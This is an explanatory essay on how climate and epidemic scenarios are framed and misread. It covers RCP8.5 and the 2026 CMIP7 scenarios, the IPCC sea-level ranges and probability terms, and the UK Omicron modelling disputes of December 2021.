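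The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction about readers. In 2011 the developers wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four pathways, but many readers then treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. The developers did have views on likelihood. In the Carbon Brief article *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), van Vuuren calls RCP8.5 a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and adds that "it was always meant like that". Both statements can be true, but readers could not have inferred the second from the first.

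Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that objective odds don't exist. In 2019 Hausfather cited two estimates. A group of energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century. The questions differ slightly, but that hardly explains a sevenfold gap.

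Still, the developers didn't need a precise number. A subjective statement such as "Most of us think this is unlikely, even without climate policy" would have been enough to stop a careful reader from making the main error, which was calling RCP8.5 the expected outcome.

### The 2026 scenarios

In April 2026, the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate simulations proposed seven of them in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). CMIP, now in its seventh phase, coordinates the world's climate modelling groups. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, climate policy has emerged and recent emissions have grown more slowly.

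The climate paper defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring" and calls plausibility a subjective judgement. It therefore rules out SSP5-8.5's emissions in the strict sense but gives no threshold, unlike the Yucca Mountain rule. "Implausible" might mean below 5% or below 0.1%, and two of the paper's authors could have had different figures in mind. The paper also acknowledges that the future might fall outside its range.

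The group gives no probabilities for the scenarios it kept. Other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but Van Vuuren and colleagues think these depend on judgements that too few researchers share. They do go slightly further than the developers of 2011 by roughly ranking the scenarios. The High scenario should have emissions "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario emissions as low as plausible, so they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between.

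They also try to keep the new scenarios from being misread as RCP8.5 was. They state that High is not a "business-as-usual" scenario and that Medium, which keeps 2025 policies in place for the rest of the century, should not be considered "most likely". The new set has no baseline without climate policy. In High, governments roll back the policies they already have, perhaps because of public opposition to wind farms or worries about jobs and energy security.

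Every scenario assumes that climate change does no damage to society. In High, for example, several degrees of warming don't affect harvests or economic growth. The scenarios leave out the damage because other researchers will use the results to estimate it, and would count it twice if it were already included. The group therefore judged High plausible only for an imaginary world without such damage. In reality, the damage might slow the economy or push governments to act, and either would tend to lower emissions. The group says that assuming no damage matters most for the high scenarios.

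The final figures came out in September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the new and old scenarios through the same simple climate model. Full climate models may give different results.

| Scenario | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | About 7,600 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
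| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Low | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

The three scenarios missing from the table start on one path and later cut emissions steeply. The highest scenarios in the three previous rounds all led to warming of 4.6 to 4.9°C, so the top of the range has dropped by more than a degree. The bottom has risen a little, because emissions didn't fall after 2020 as the lowest of the old scenarios had assumed. Even Very Low now passes 1.5°C before falling back towards it.

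### The president's claim and the fact-check

On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted" that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A 2025 White House executive order had already criticised federal agencies' use of the scenario.

McSweeney and colleagues took the "committee" to be the IPCC and found the claim false. The IPCC reviews research and doesn't own or develop the scenarios, and it has published nothing calling any of them wrong. The new scenarios come from CMIP, which is part of the World Climate Research Programme. McSweeney and colleagues also point out that scenarios are not predictions, so RCP8.5's projections would be wrong only if the climate responded differently to the emissions it assumes.

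The fact-check is right on each point, though it understates how involved the IPCC has been with the scenarios. The panel published its own scenarios in 2000, and researchers discussed the choice of the four pathways at an IPCC expert meeting in 2007. The World Climate Research Programme also has UN sponsors. The president could accurately have said that the researchers who design scenarios for climate models now judge RCP8.5's level of emissions implausible.

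Some newspapers made the same mistake as the president. The *Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", treating RCP8.5 as a forecast, as had the papers that called it business as usual. The group had in fact consulted publicly on its plans, with an open review in 2024 and another when it submitted the paper. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt responded more angrily than the fact-checkers, calling the hostile account of a routine update "bad faith BS" in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026).

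### Never plausible, no longer plausible, or misused

Critics and defenders of RCP8.5 often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the scenario was implausible from the start, that it became implausible later, and that people misused it. The third could be true even if RCP8.5 had always been plausible, because presenting a future with a 10% chance as the expected one is a mistake whether or not that future occurs.

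The misuse of RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual scenario is well established. Van Vuuren calls that label "incorrect", Riahi regrets his wording, and the IPCC has told people to stop using the scenario this way. They disagree with Pielke mainly about how serious the misuse was and who was at fault. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, call the misuse a failure of self-correction in science. Hausfather calls it something of a breakdown in communication between energy system modelers and climate modelers. Pielke doesn't allege a conspiracy, and says the case for strong climate policy doesn't depend on RCP8.5.

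He does argue that choosing forcing levels before any social and economic scenarios created a "plausibility vacuum", in which nobody had to ask whether a real society could produce such emissions. This criticism is partly fair. Riahi's paper described the society behind RCP8.5 in detail, including its 12 billion people and its coal use. But the developers left those assumptions out of the data that climate modellers downloaded, so many users probably never saw them.

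Pielke claims in *No, RCP8.5 did not become implausible because of climate policy* (2026) that RCP8.5 and other extreme scenarios "were never plausible". That claim is harder to settle. His best evidence is the amount of coal the scenario assumes. The journalist Revkin says the scenario's end began with a 2017 paper by Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, who called futures with so much coal "exceptionally unlikely" and doubted that the world had enough recoverable coal to supply them. Pielke adds that the models behind the other three pathways could not reach a forcing of 8.5.

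Some evidence available in 2011 supported RCP8.5. Global CO2 emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, clean energy was expensive, and about 40 published scenarios had a forcing similar to RCP8.5's. Those scenarios may have shared assumptions, so they are weaker support than 40 independent estimates. Exceeding today's fossil fuel reserves does not by itself make a scenario implausible, because reserves include only the deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. The new High scenario also exceeds them.

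The design group's phrase "have become implausible" suggests that the emissions were once plausible. Chris Smith, one of its members, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 wasn't implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". He and Pielke could disagree about this even if they agreed on every probability. Suppose the chance of such high emissions was 3% in 2011 and is 0.1% now. If "implausible" means below 1%, RCP8.5 has become implausible, but if it means below 5%, RCP8.5 was never plausible. Without a stated threshold, much of the argument is about what "implausible" means.

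In *On the death of RCP8.5* (May 2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate how much warming the world has avoided. Their provisional figure for the Medium scenario is 2.8°C, which is 1.7°C below RCP8.5. They do not attribute all of that difference to policy and technology, because RCP8.5 was never likely. They instead compare the Medium figure with the average of the baselines in an IPCC database, about 3.5°C, which gives a reduction of about 0.7°C.

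This estimate is reasonable but rough. Neither an average nor a percentile of published baselines is a probability-weighted forecast, and Hausfather and colleagues say that nobody can know what path the world would otherwise have taken. Many of the baselines already assumed some of the fall in clean energy prices, so 0.7°C may be too low. Climate Action Tracker lowered its estimate of warming under current policies by about 1°C between 2015 and 2026. Using the final Medium figure of 2.9°C, however, would reduce the estimate from 0.7°C to 0.6°C.

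The estimate also can't separate the effects of policy from those of technology. Germany and Japan subsidised solar panels when they were expensive, which helped to make them cheap, and cheap panels then spread to countries with little climate policy. Pielke's objection to crediting policy is strongest against the 1.7°C figure, which Hausfather, Peters and Forster also reject. They also allow that a tripling of emissions "may never have been particularly plausible", though they think a doubling was possible, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest.

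### High emissions and a strong climate response

Dropping RCP8.5 does not by itself rule out the worst warming, which depends on both how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds. That response depends on how sensitive temperatures are to the gases and on how much CO2 the oceans and land will absorb. The 2026 paper rules out the far end of the emissions tail but leaves the climate-response tail unchanged.

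In the table above, the 95th percentile for Medium is 3.9°C, above High's median of 3.3°C. A world that keeps its current policies but has a sensitive climate could therefore end up hotter than one that abandons them and has an average climate. Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 under Medium at about 3%.

Medium may even contribute more than High to the risk of reaching 4°C. Suppose, using made-up weights, that a reader gives Medium a 60% chance and High a 10% chance. Medium has a 3% chance of reaching 4°C, so it contributes 60% × 3%, or 1.8%. High's range suggests perhaps a 12% chance, so it contributes 10% × 12%, or 1.2%. With other weights, High could contribute more. But a planner who worried only about high emissions would overlook a good part of the risk.

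The opposite mistake is to combine high-end emissions with a high-end climate response without noticing. The 95th percentile of warming under SSP5-8.5 is 6.2°C. If those emissions had a 5% chance, the chance of reaching 6.2°C or more by that route would be about 0.25%, because it requires both the high emissions and a response in the top 5%. Calling 6.2°C the "5% case" would overstate that probability twentyfold.

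The tails also differ in how well scientists can estimate them. Scientists estimate the probabilities for the climate's response from hundreds of model runs, adjusted to match observed warming. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection to probabilities was about human choices and doesn't apply to the physics, so climate reports can give percentiles for the warming on each path while giving no probability for the path itself.

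Earlier rounds of climate simulations left out part of the second tail, the chance that warming would make soils and oceans absorb less CO2, because modellers had to use preset CO2 concentrations. When researchers fed RCP8.5's emissions into their models instead, concentrations came out 44 parts per million higher on average. Most of the new simulations will start from emissions, so their results will include this uncertainty.

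High warming also remains possible after 2100. Hausfather estimates about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 under the High scenario and about 25% under Medium. A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate how 4°C of warming would affect crops may therefore still be a good guide to those effects, although its dates are probably too early. A sea-level study would be a less reliable guide, because sea level depends on how long the warmth has lasted as well as on the temperature.

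## Sea-level projections that left out fast ice loss

Sea level depends on both how warm the climate gets and how quickly the ice sheets flow into the ocean. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, a range that left out any future acceleration in that flow. The IPCC explained beside the figures that it had no sound way to estimate an acceleration, which it did not consider improbable. Much of the press nevertheless treated 0.59 metres as the new upper limit.

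### How an ice sheet can lose ice quickly

An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses some by melting at the surface, and models can calculate both. It also loses ice by flowing into the sea, which is much harder to model. Around Antarctica, floating ice shelves, anchored in places on islands, hold back the ice on land. If warmer water or air destroys a shelf, the ice behind it speeds up. Meltwater can also trickle down cracks and lubricate the base of the ice.

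West Antarctica is the main worry, because most of its ice rests on ground below sea level. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav 2023) describes a further danger, marine ice-cliff instability. When an ice shelf disappears, it may leave a cliff of ice at the water's edge that is too tall to support itself. If the cliff collapses, it exposes another one behind it, so the retreat could keep itself going.

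### Why the 2007 range stopped at 0.59 metres

In the years before the 2007 report, glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had sped up in ways that scientists could not explain with existing models. The IPCC assumed that the extra ice loss observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate for the rest of the century.

That assumption added very little. RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, gave the best estimates for the highest-emissions scenario. Expanding seawater added 28 cm and mountain glaciers 12 cm. Extra snow on Antarctica reduced the rise by 3 cm, and the faster flow offset this by adding 3 cm. The total was 40 cm, with no net contribution from the two ice sheets. The 59 cm figure was the top of the range of model results for the same scenario.

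The IPCC stated in its table heading that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and explained in the text that "a basis in published literature is lacking". As an illustration, it calculated that ice flow increasing in step with temperature would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range. It could not exclude larger values, but wrote that "understanding of these effects is too limited to assess their likelihood".

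Earlier IPCC authors had come much closer to ruling out a large Antarctic contribution within about a century. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) compare the wording of successive reports. The 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports also left rapid ice loss out of their projection tables, but their authors judged such a contribution "unlikely" in 1990, of "low" likelihood in 1995 and "very unlikely" in 2001. Readers who looked only at the numbers could not have known that the omission reflected a judgement of improbability in 2001 but an admission of ignorance in 2007.

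### How people read the top of the range

The RealClimate article was by Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist who had been in the German delegation at the meeting that approved the IPCC's summary. He complained that many articles had presented the new range as good news. Some reported that the IPCC had cut its upper figure from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm, and others reported a cut to 43 cm.

But the older 88 cm figure included an allowance for uncertainty about the ice, though not for a collapse in West Antarctica, and the newer 59 cm figure had no such allowance. The older range also extended to 2100 instead of the 2090s and covered 95% of the model results instead of 90%. On the same basis, the central estimates had hardly changed. Scientists had become less sure about the ice, yet the published range had narrowed, partly because its authors described that uncertainty in the text instead of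 including it in the range.

Rahmstorf gave other reasons why 59 cm was not the worst case. The sea-level models left out the possibility that warming would release more carbon from land and ocean, which he thought could add roughly 15 cm. They also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the measured rise was 1.8 mm. He thought nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre, though he did not predict one.

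The German delegation proposed removing ice acceleration from the table entirely, so that readers could see exactly what was missing. No one supported the proposal, partly because the authors could not recalculate the figures quickly. The change would have lowered the range slightly and probably made it less misleading, since a range that includes a little ice flow looks complete.

Some readers noticed the caveat. *Future Sea Level Changes*, a US Environmental Protection Agency page archived in January 2009, repeated it and gave upper figures of 48 to 79 cm, depending on emissions, if ice flow increases with temperature. In 2009, British scientists also developed a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning. Kopp and colleagues think other users may have planned from the table alone, but they don't count them, so there is better evidence of misreading by journalists than by engineers.

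### The storyline approaching two metres

Later reports gave higher ranges for sea-level rise and more prominence to possible rises above those ranges. The figures below are for the highest emissions scenario in each report.

| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100 | Type of range | Faster ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | 5th to 95th percentile of models, no likelihood given | Could add 0.1–0.2 m, and more cannot be excluded |
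| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Likely | Collapse of parts of Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m | Likely | Higher values possible (low confidence) |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | Likely (medium confidence) | A rise approaching 2 m cannot be ruled out (low confidence) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A contributor to the 2013 report told Live Science's *Rough Waters Ahead* that the emissions scenarios, the periods and several other components had also changed, so the new figures were not simply the old ones raised or lowered.

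By 2013 the authors felt able to include some acceleration of the ice in their main range. They wrote that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet resting below sea level could push the rise substantially above that range this century. They had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre.

In 2021 the IPCC used several methods to project changes in the ice sheets and grouped the results into two ranges. The main range came from methods that combined many ice-sheet models. A wider range, in which the IPCC had only low confidence, also drew on a survey of experts and a single model in which ice cliffs can collapse. According to the IPCC's summary, as quoted in RealClimate (2021), a global rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes".

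That sentence applies only to SSP5-8.5, the "very high" emissions scenario that succeeded RCP8.5. A writer could fairly say that the IPCC considers a rise of almost two metres possible if emissions are extremely high, but not that it expects such a rise or has estimated how likely one is.

The second mistake is to assume that somebody has calculated a low probability for this future. Most people who see only the IPCC's label for it, a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", will make that mistake. A storyline describes a chain of physical events, in this case strong warming, the early loss of ice shelves, collapsing cliffs in Antarctica and faster melting in Greenland. The IPCC defines a low-likelihood outcome as one whose probability is "low or not well known". Kopp and colleagues, some of whom wrote the sea-level chapter, explain that "not well known" is the part that matters here.

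The storyline's construction is also less reassuring than its name. The authors drew its curve using the highest 83rd-percentile value from any of the ice-sheet methods. Under the method that gave that value, sea level has about a 17% chance of rising above the curve if emissions follow SSP5-8.5. Other methods put the chance far lower, and the authors had no agreed way to weight them.

The methods diverge even more over longer periods. For 2300, under the same emissions, the model that includes collapsing ice cliffs gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the others give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. These ranges do not overlap, so no method supports the midpoint between them, roughly 8 metres.

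### What "likely" means and what readers take it to mean

The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Virtually certain" means more than 99%, "very likely" more than 90% and "likely" more than 66%. "Unlikely" means less than 33%, "very unlikely" less than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1%. The IPCC rates confidence separately, from low to high, based on how good the evidence is and how well experts agree.

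A "likely" range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, so up to a third of the probability can lie outside it. If that third is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of a rise above the top is as high as one in six, which is a high risk for anyone choosing a site for a power station.

Even specialists have misread these ranges. The 2013 IPCC authors took the 5th to 95th percentiles of their models, which would normally be a 90% range, but called it only "likely", meaning about 66%, because they judged that the models understated the uncertainty. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers without an IPCC author to help interpret them. Four treated the range as having a 90% chance of containing the actual rise, one used the standard definition of "likely" as at least 66%, and none used the intended meaning of about 66%. If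 the rise is as likely to be above the range as below it, a planner who read it as a 90% range would put the chance of exceeding the top at 5% instead of 17%.

Four of the five tried to allow for an Antarctic collapse, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason. That experience helped persuade the 2021 authors to put their low-confidence figures in the main tables.

Psychologists have tested how the general public reads the same words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers through the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and gave best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability its authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, and another could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. A third group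 saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate without ranges in the text | Median estimate with ranges in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numerical ranges, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This could matter for tail risks, because readers may think an event that the IPCC puts below 10% has a one-in-three chance. Access to the definitions helped only slightly. Putting the numbers in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's meaning from 53% to 41%.

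Some of the "unlikely" sentences were awkward double negatives. In one, it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The double negatives might have confused people, though Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

A much larger study gave similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages to eight IPCC sentences. In every sample, people placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

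Budescu recommends always printing the numbers and also changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Good evidence supports the first proposal. The second would produce more agreement, but partly by letting "very likely" cover lower probabilities, so readers would learn less from the phrase.

These experiments do not explain why the sea-level ranges were misread. The volunteers understood "likely" fairly well and gave too little weight to stronger words, while the regional assessments gave too much weight to the "likely" range. The mistake in the assessments probably came from the percentiles in the IPCC's footnote, not from the word "likely". Nobody in the experiments had to judge what lay above the top of a range.

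### Possible, impossible and neither

When scientists cannot give a probability, they can still sort futures by what they know about them. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a way to do this in *What's the worst case* (2010). As he restates it in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), scientists have "verified" a possibility when they have shown that it is consistent with everything they know, which does not mean that it will happen. They have "falsified" one when they have shown that it contradicts what they know. Many futures that people have described are neither verified nor falsified, because nobody has shown whether they are possible.

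The world's mountain glaciers held only enough ice to raise the sea by 15 to 37 cm, so they could not add a metre. But no one had shown whether West Antarctica could add a metre by 2100. The 2007 IPCC report left that scenario out of its table and mentioned it in the text only as one of the "larger values". Readers who took 0.59 metres as the limit were treating an unresolved scenario as impossible.

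Betz's "impossible" is stricter than "ruled out" as used here. The 2001 authors ruled out a West Antarctic collapse this century because they thought it too improbable, but they had not shown that it would contradict anything known.

Betz's standard for "possible" is also strict. Climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, so he thinks a model run alone does not show that its result could happen. Katzav objects that climate scientists do not work this way. He proposes calling a future possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits at least approximate knowledge of how the relevant part of the world works. By that standard, an imperfect simulation of collapsing ice cliffs could establish a possibility if it gets the basic mechanism roughly right. Katzav's definition seems more usable for sea level, because nearly every projection would fail Betz's test, including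 the ordinary ones in the IPCC's table.

Authors have to decide which futures to report. Reporting only those shown to be possible will understate the danger whenever the science is young, as it was in 2007, but reporting everything not yet shown to be impossible may leave no useful upper limit. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), Betz suggests reporting both kinds with separate labels, which is close to what the IPCC did in 2021 with its two levels of confidence.

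### Whether planners can use an open-ended list

One objection to Betz's scheme is that planners can't prepare for everything that nobody has disproved. A city that raised its sea wall for every conceivable collapse would have no money left for hospitals. Betz partly concedes this, accepting that his scheme calls the standard rules of rational decision-making into question. Following the rule "Prepare for the worst possible case", for instance, leads to different decisions depending on whether the unresolved futures count as possible.

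Treating model results only as possibilities may also throw away information. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* argues that models provide evidence about probabilities in at least some cases, and that scientists should decide case by case. This approach suits sea level well because scientists understand the expansion of warming water well enough to give percentiles, but not the collapse of ice cliffs.

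People who favour reporting the unresolved futures reply that planners need not give them all equal weight. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* proposes asking how remote each possibility is once it has passed the first test. Planners can also choose a future to suit the decision. California's 2018 guidance told them to use the 83rd percentile where they could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario based on a global rise of 2.5 metres where they could tolerate almost none. In 2019, the IPCC similarly suggested using the likely range for investments that are easy to adapt and higher values for critical infrastructure.

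Building in stages makes the problem smaller still. Suppose a low wall costs $100 million and a high one $250 million. A low wall on foundations strong enough to raise later costs $120 million, plus another $100 million if the city has to raise it. The adaptable wall costs at most $220 million, so it is cheaper than the high wall whatever the sea does. Compared with the ordinary low wall, which the city would have to replace with the high one if the sea rose too far, it is worth the extra money if the chance of needing more height is above about 13%. The city still needs a rough idea of the probability, but not a precise one. (These are invented prices, and they ignore interest and the damage from any flood before the city acts.)

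The objection is strongest for decisions that nobody can adjust later, such as where to put a nuclear plant. A long list of unresolved futures is hard to use for these decisions, but omitting them only hides the difficulty.

### Ice science since the 2021 report

Newer research has made collapsing ice cliffs look less likely to dominate ice loss this century. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) used three models to remove the floating ice from Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica. The exposed cliff did not begin a runaway retreat before 2100 in any of them. When they forced the glacier back to expose a taller cliff, the ice thinned and flowed forward fast enough to stabilize the cliff.

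The simulations make one route to the two-metre storyline a more remote possibility, and they weaken the case for relying on the single model that the IPCC used for cliff collapse. They don't make the storyline impossible in Betz's terms, because they covered one region and the storyline also includes other ways of losing ice.

The long-term outlook has not improved. In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence from past warm periods, recent observations and models, and concluded that even if warming stayed at its present level of about 1.2°C, the sea would probably rise by several metres over the coming centuries. The two papers are compatible because an ice sheet can be committed to a large loss that takes much longer than a century.

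The storyline's emissions are also out of date, because the designers of the 2026 climate scenarios judged SSP5-8.5's emissions implausible. The IPCC had produced its low-confidence sea-level projections only for SSP5-8.5 and for a low-emissions scenario, in which the unstable processes added relatively little. The new High scenario lies between the two. Kopp and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was not enough research to estimate, even with low confidence, what level of emissions might make those processes important. The two-metre figure therefore can't simply be applied to High, but dropping SSP5-8.5 does not rule out rapid ice loss under High.

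## Omicron models in Britain and the disputed mild scenario

British emergency planners have usually worked with one bad case for each danger, called the reasonable worst case. In December 2021, as the new Omicron variant of Covid spread, the government's modelling advisers instead published several scenarios, and a magazine editor accused them of leaving out the mild one. He was right about one influential study but wrong about the advisers' own summary, which already allowed for a milder virus, though its readers had no way of knowing that.

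### Planning for a reasonable worst case

A reasonable worst case is a bad outcome that is "unlikely but not impossible", in the words of the UK government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Planners of public services use one because they usually lose more by preparing too little than by preparing too much. If each missing hospital bed does nine times as much harm as each empty one, for example, expected harm is lowest when the hospital has enough beds for the 90th percentile of demand. Publishing a reasonable worst case therefore means endorsing it as possible and worth preparing for, but not as likely.

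Planners still have to prepare for the right dangers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), examined Britain's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals and other health trusts, lists five criticisms from the report. The first two are that the government relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and that it planned to cope with a disease rather than stop its spread.

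The assessments covered new infectious diseases other than influenza but treated them as a much smaller danger. The government's 2017 public risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in a flu pandemic and up to 100 in an outbreak of a new disease. By March 2022, Covid had been the underlying cause of about 140,000 deaths, the head of the statistics regulator told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022).

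The list included new diseases, but none that spread as widely as influenza. Planners had chosen 100 deaths as the bad case for the new-disease entry, but a reader could easily have taken that figure as the most that any new disease might cause.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from single worst cases towards a wider range of scenarios. A wider range makes omissions less likely, but readers then need to know how likely each scenario is. In December 2021, the modellers would not give these likelihoods.

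### The scenarios of December 2021

South Africa reported Omicron on 24 November 2021, and England confirmed its first cases three days later. By mid-December infections were doubling about every two days. The government took scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Graham Medley, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), chaired SAGE's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, which compared results from several university teams.

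The minutes of the *Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021), held on 7 December, mention early signs from South Africa that hospital patients with Omicron were less ill than those in earlier waves. The scientists had low confidence in this, partly because the patients so far were younger. They had high confidence that severity would affect the number of admissions much less than the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity would. The next day the government announced "Plan B", which meant masks, working from home and Covid passes for nightclubs and large events.

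On 11 December, Barnard, Davies and colleagues at LSHTM finished the first detailed study, *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* (2021). They combined two assumptions about how well Omicron evades immunity with two about how well booster vaccines work, which gave four scenarios under Plan B. The median peaks ranged from 2,410 to 7,190 hospital admissions a day, compared with a peak of 3,800 in January 2021.

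In all four, the team assumed that Omicron was as dangerous as Delta, the variant it was replacing, to someone with no vaccination or earlier infection. A smaller share of infected people went to hospital in the model than with Delta, because Omicron infected more people who already had some protection.

Analysts at the bank JP Morgan then reworked the study to assume a milder virus, citing evidence from South Africa. They told clients that Covid patients would fill a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier, and that hospitals could manage this without further restrictions.

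The modelling committee met on 15 December and SAGE on the 16th. On the 18th the government published the committee's summary (SPI-M-O, 2021), which gave ranges for three possible policies. "Step 2" was similar to the rules of April and May 2021, when pubs could serve customers only outdoors. "Step 1" was similar to the stricter rules just before that.

| Policy | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
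|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Step 1 | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

With the rules already in force, the lowest modelled peak was 600 deaths a day. Commentators often gave the range as 200 to 6,000, but those two figures come from scenarios with different policies.

A note above the committee's table reads "These are not forecasts or predictions", but the committee did make forecasts elsewhere in the document. It considered it "highly likely" (defined as 80 to 90%) that England would have between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year, and "almost certain" that infections under Plan B would peak much higher than in the previous winter. A careful reader would therefore have treated the short-term figures as forecasts and the table as projections, but few newspaper readers had the chance to do so.

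### Nelson's question and Medley's answers

Fraser Nelson, then editor of the *Spectator*, questioned Medley on Twitter the day the summary came out. Nelson asked in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* why the modellers had not published a scenario like JP Morgan's. He argued that if changing one assumption removed the need for a lockdown, ministers and the public ought to know.

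Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He said that officials discuss with modellers what they need to inform policy, and that decision-makers are generally interested only in "situations where decisions have to be made".

Nelson concluded that the modellers had a narrow brief to produce bad scenarios, without having to say how plausible they were. He also regretted the loss of the older practice of giving ministers a central scenario alongside the reasonable worst case. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist who had recently advised the government on vaccines, said Medley's answers revealed "a fundamental problem of scientific ethics". Nelson doubted that the health secretary had asked only for scenarios that supported a lockdown. He suspected that any such instruction came from someone else, but had no evidence that one was given.

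His reasoning was good, though. If modellers kept only the scenarios that call for action, ministers would see no others. And a mild scenario can change a decision even if it would require no action itself. Suppose restrictions do 10 units of harm to society and prevent 30 units if the virus is severe, but prevent none if it is mild. They are worth imposing only if the chance of a severe virus is above one in three. Ministers who see only the severe case have no reason to ask about that chance. Medley himself later told MPs that "Do nothing" is a policy decision too.

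### Which studies included a milder virus

The charge fits the first LSHTM study, which had no run with reduced severity. According to the Spectator, Imperial College London also assumed that Omicron was as virulent as Delta in figures published at about the same time.

It doesn't fit the work of the University of Warwick, the other team behind the committee's summary. Its first results, by Keeling, Guzman-Rincon and colleagues (2021), in *Early Omicron Results*, were ready on 13 December. The team ran its model at several levels of severity, down to 20% of Delta's. By 19 December it was using four levels: 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. (Medley told MPs at one point that the 13 December work went down to 10%, and at another that it went down to 20%. Two of the Warwick modellers later gave 20% as the lower figure for the results that SAGE considered on the 16th.)

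The committee's table also allowed for a milder virus. In an annex to a statement dated 19 December, SPI-M-O's chairs (2021) explained that the table used Warwick's runs at 20% to 50% of Delta's severity. The peak of 6,000 deaths a day therefore assumed a virus less severe than Delta. At full severity and with limited controls, Warwick's central estimate was 25,000 admissions a day, far above the table's maximum of 10,000. The committee had left out Warwick's worst runs, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten ministers.

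Readers could not have known this on 18 December. The summary listed severity as an uncertainty but did not give the values the committee had used. It also noted "no strong evidence" that Omicron was more or less severe than Delta, so most readers would have assumed that the table used Delta's severity.

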